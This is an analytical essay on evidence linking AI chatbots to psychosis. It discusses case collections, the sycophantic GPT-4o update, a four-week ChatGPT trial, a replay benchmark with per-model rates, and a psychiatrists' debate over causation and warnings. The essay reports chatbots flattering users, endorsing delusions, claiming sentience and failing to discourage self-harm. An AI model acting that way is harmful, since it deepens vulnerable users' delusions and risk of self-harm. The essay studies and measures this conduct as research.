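Such a study would prove that chatbots cause psychosis, but these rates would not show which third of the patients would otherwise have stayed well. The chatbot would probably not be the cause of any given patient's illness unless the chat log or medical history provided further evidence that it was. The share of patients who would otherwise have stayed well passes 50% only when the rate among users is more than double the rate among non-users. The calculation also misses people who would have become ill anyway, but years later without the chatbot.

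### Did an update cause the cases of 2025?

In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 86 of the 185 accounts give a month for the start of the harm, and most of those months are between April and September 2025. The researchers note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. That same month, ChatGPT also gained the ability to draw on past conversations. The researchers add that the cluster may simply reflect growing use.

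The GPT-4o update alone can't explain all of the best-known cases. OpenAI released it on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the release, and the strange emails to OpenAI's leaders began in March. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, after the withdrawal had begun. But GPT-4o could be very sycophantic before and after the update, so these dates don't rule out the model as a cause.

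The way the accounts were collected could also have produced the cluster. The form was open from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, and the median length of symptoms was four months. If people typically filled in the form about four months after their trouble began, most of the dates would fall between April and October 2025, even if the true rate of harm had been constant for years. The New York Times published Brooks's story the day after the first responses came in, which probably encouraged others with recent experiences to look for help.

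Growth in use is another partial explanation. ChatGPT went from roughly 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million in October. The number of reported new cases fell after September even though use kept growing. This seems to count against the explanation, but later cases may be underreported, because someone who became ill in December had only weeks to realise what had happened and find the form before the data ended.

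Data from another company, Anthropic, offer a rough check. Among rated Claude conversations, the potential for users to be misled or to give up their own judgment rose sharply around June 2025. Signs that users had actually been affected also increased that summer, then fell towards the end of the year. An update to ChatGPT can't have changed Claude's replies, so the rise may be due to something both products shared, such as people confiding in chatbots more. But Anthropic had also released new models in May, and people who rate conversations are not typical users.

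OpenAI could test the memory feature much better than any outsider. It gave the feature to paying subscribers first, and at the beginning left out users in the EU and the UK. Analysts could compare the change among people who got the feature with the change over the same months among people who didn't:

effect of memory = (after − before, with memory) − (after − before, without memory)

If flagged delusions rose from 10 to 18 per 100,000 users in the first group and from 10 to 14 in the second, memory would account for 4 of the 8 additional cases per 100,000 in the first group. General growth, press coverage and the season would affect both groups and cancel out. Differences between paying subscribers and other users would matter only if the two groups' rates would have changed differently without the feature. Outsiders can't do this analysis with 86 dates from a support group's form.

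### What a four-week trial could and couldn't show

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies that combined usage data, a survey and an experiment. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence.

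Fang, Liu and colleagues describe the experiment in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

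Participants who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their subject, but tended to be less emotionally dependent. Those who used voice at first seemed less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but this difference shrank among heavy users. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

These results differ greatly in how much they show about cause. The trial assigned conversation topics at random, so the difference in loneliness between those groups is good evidence that the topic had an effect. Participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use could have made them lonelier, or loneliness could have led them to chat more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

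It was also far too small and short to detect rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000 each year, a group of 981 people would have an average of 0.08 cases in four weeks. Suppose psychosis normally begins in 30 people per 100,000 each year and a chatbot doubles that rate. A trial would need about 78,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Only a company with a huge number of users could run that trial. When the company has a safer model ready, it could run the trial fairly ethically by releasing that model to a random half of users first.

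Smaller experiments can measure early signs instead. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing chatbots set to different levels of sycophancy. After a short conversation, participants would be asked how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue the conversation. Their sleep would be recorded that night. Changes in certainty are common enough to study in a trial of ordinary size, though such a change is not psychosis.

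They also warn against relying on transcripts alone, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and some of a psychiatrist's highest-risk patients barely talk. They therefore want clinicians to report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their logs, and link those logs to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

### Replaying real conversations

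*DelusionEval* (August 2026) tests chatbots on messages from people who say they were harmed. Moore and colleagues selected 589 stretches of conversation, most close to 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had behaved in a worrying way or had discouraged harm. They gave the model being tested the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They repeated this for each of the user's later messages, always using the original conversation as the history. Another language model judged each reply for one of 16 behaviours.

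This is a real experiment on chatbots' output, because every model gets the same user, the same history and the same message. Any consistent difference in the replies must come from the models. The results below are percentages of replies:

| | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
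| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

The first two rows show how easy it would be to exaggerate progress. Most of the original replies whose model is known came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o did much better when the researchers tested it again. Part of the reason is that they picked conversations in which things had gone wrong, so a new reply from the same model would often be better by chance. A fair estimate of progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is therefore the fall from 36.7% to 1.2%, not from 85.4%.

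The other part of the reason may be that the app differs from the model that developers can test. The users may have had custom instructions, memory from other chats or a slightly different version of GPT-4o. If so, the test makes all the models look safer than they are in actual use.

In this design, the user's next message always responds to the old chatbot's reply, not the new one's, so the new chatbot could score worse or better than it would in live conversations. A chatbot that challenged a delusion at the start might have ended the episode within minutes and never reached the conversations on which it scored badly. Or the user might have argued until it agreed. Only a study with live conversations could show which is more likely.

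*DelusionEval* can establish that one model endorses delusions more often than another in these conversations, but not how many users either would harm. Small differences between models mean little, because the judge, GPT-5.1, is also an OpenAI product and agreed with human labellers about as often as the classifier in the log study did. A gap of 1.2% to 62.3% is far too large to be due to the judge.

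### Do findings about retired models still matter?

Most of the detailed evidence about AI-associated delusions concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has removed from its consumer app. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that a rate of bad replies measured in 2025 would seriously overestimate the rate for OpenAI's products in 2026. They also partly support OpenAI's statements that its newer models respond better.

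But newer models aren't reliably safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which did so in 18.5% of replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 61.9%, compared with 47.7% for the 2.5 version. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and nobody can assume their successors are better without rerunning the test.

Long conversations also remain a problem. GPT-5.4, which had some of the best scores in the table, was the model that failed to discourage self-harm more often when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Adding 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

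The old cases will probably remain useful for understanding people longer than for understanding products. Users will still lose sleep, hide their conversations and find flattery convincing, whichever model they use. Doctors can therefore learn from a GPT-4o case which questions to ask a patient today, but a company or regulator needs current data to know the current risk.

### Østergaard and Torous

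Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, and John Torous can seem to disagree. In Aarhus University's announcement, Østergaard says that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Torous tells Harvard that after reading about "AI psychosis" he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came.

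Østergaard and Torous are closer on the facts than this suggests. Østergaard accepts that his study doesn't demonstrate causation and that causation is difficult to prove. Torous accepts that chatbots can validate unreasonable thoughts and worsen existing delusions. His "very rare" applies to a narrower claim, as the four roles that he and his co-authors distinguish make clear. A chatbot can be a catalyst that triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier that worsens existing symptoms, a co-author that helps turn a belief into a risky plan, or merely the object of a delusion, as radio and television have often been.

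Each role implies a different outcome without the chatbot. If the chatbot was a catalyst, the person would have stayed well without it, and if it was an amplifier, they would have been less ill. If it was a co-author, they might have had the same belief but not acted on it. Someone with schizophrenia who thinks a chatbot has supernatural powers would probably have become ill anyway. Østergaard's warning is mainly about amplifiers, and Torous's doubts are mainly about catalysts, so both could be right.

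They do seem to disagree about how common the problem is. Østergaard suspects that there are many more cases than the 38 he found, while Torous sees few in emergency departments and clinics. But at the Danish rate, a psychiatrist with 300 patients would expect only 0.2 cases in 33 months, or two if the true rate were ten times higher, so no single clinic would see a surge at either rate. Patients also seldom say that a chatbot made them ill, so Torous's experience is better evidence against a large epidemic than against a hidden problem of moderate size.

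The research literature can't yet settle whether an AI system caused harm. In the review by Diel, Torous and colleagues, six of the seven articles on AI psychosis are conceptual and the other tests chatbots on invented conversations, so none studies patients. The review found no randomised trials designed to establish harm, and such trials would often be unethical.

The larger difference is over how much evidence should come before action. Torous wants researchers to agree on what "AI psychosis" means and to find out whether young and vulnerable people are at risk. Østergaard would warn patients now. A warning can be sensible long before anyone has proof, if it costs little and the harm is serious:

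warn if (probability that the risk is real) × (harm prevented if it is) > cost of the warning

Suppose that advising 1,000 people with schizophrenia to limit their chatbot use would prevent 10 hospital admissions if chatbots worsen psychosis. Suppose also that, whether or not chatbots do, the advice would deprive these people of help as valuable as preventing 2 admissions. The advice is then worthwhile if the probability that chatbots worsen psychosis is above 20%. For people who already have delusions, the Danish and American records, the donated logs and the case reports together probably justify an estimate above 20%. For 1,000 healthy adults, the same advice might prevent almost no admissions, and the help they would lose could easily outweigh that benefit.

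Østergaard also wants governments to regulate chatbots, because he thinks it's too risky to let companies decide whether their own products are safe. Regulation is a much bigger step than advising patients, but the case for it doesn't depend on proof that chatbots cause new psychosis. A better argument is that products differ. Given the same messages from the same distressed people, one company's model endorsed delusions in about 1% of its replies and another's in more than 60%, so at least some of the danger comes from choices that companies can change.
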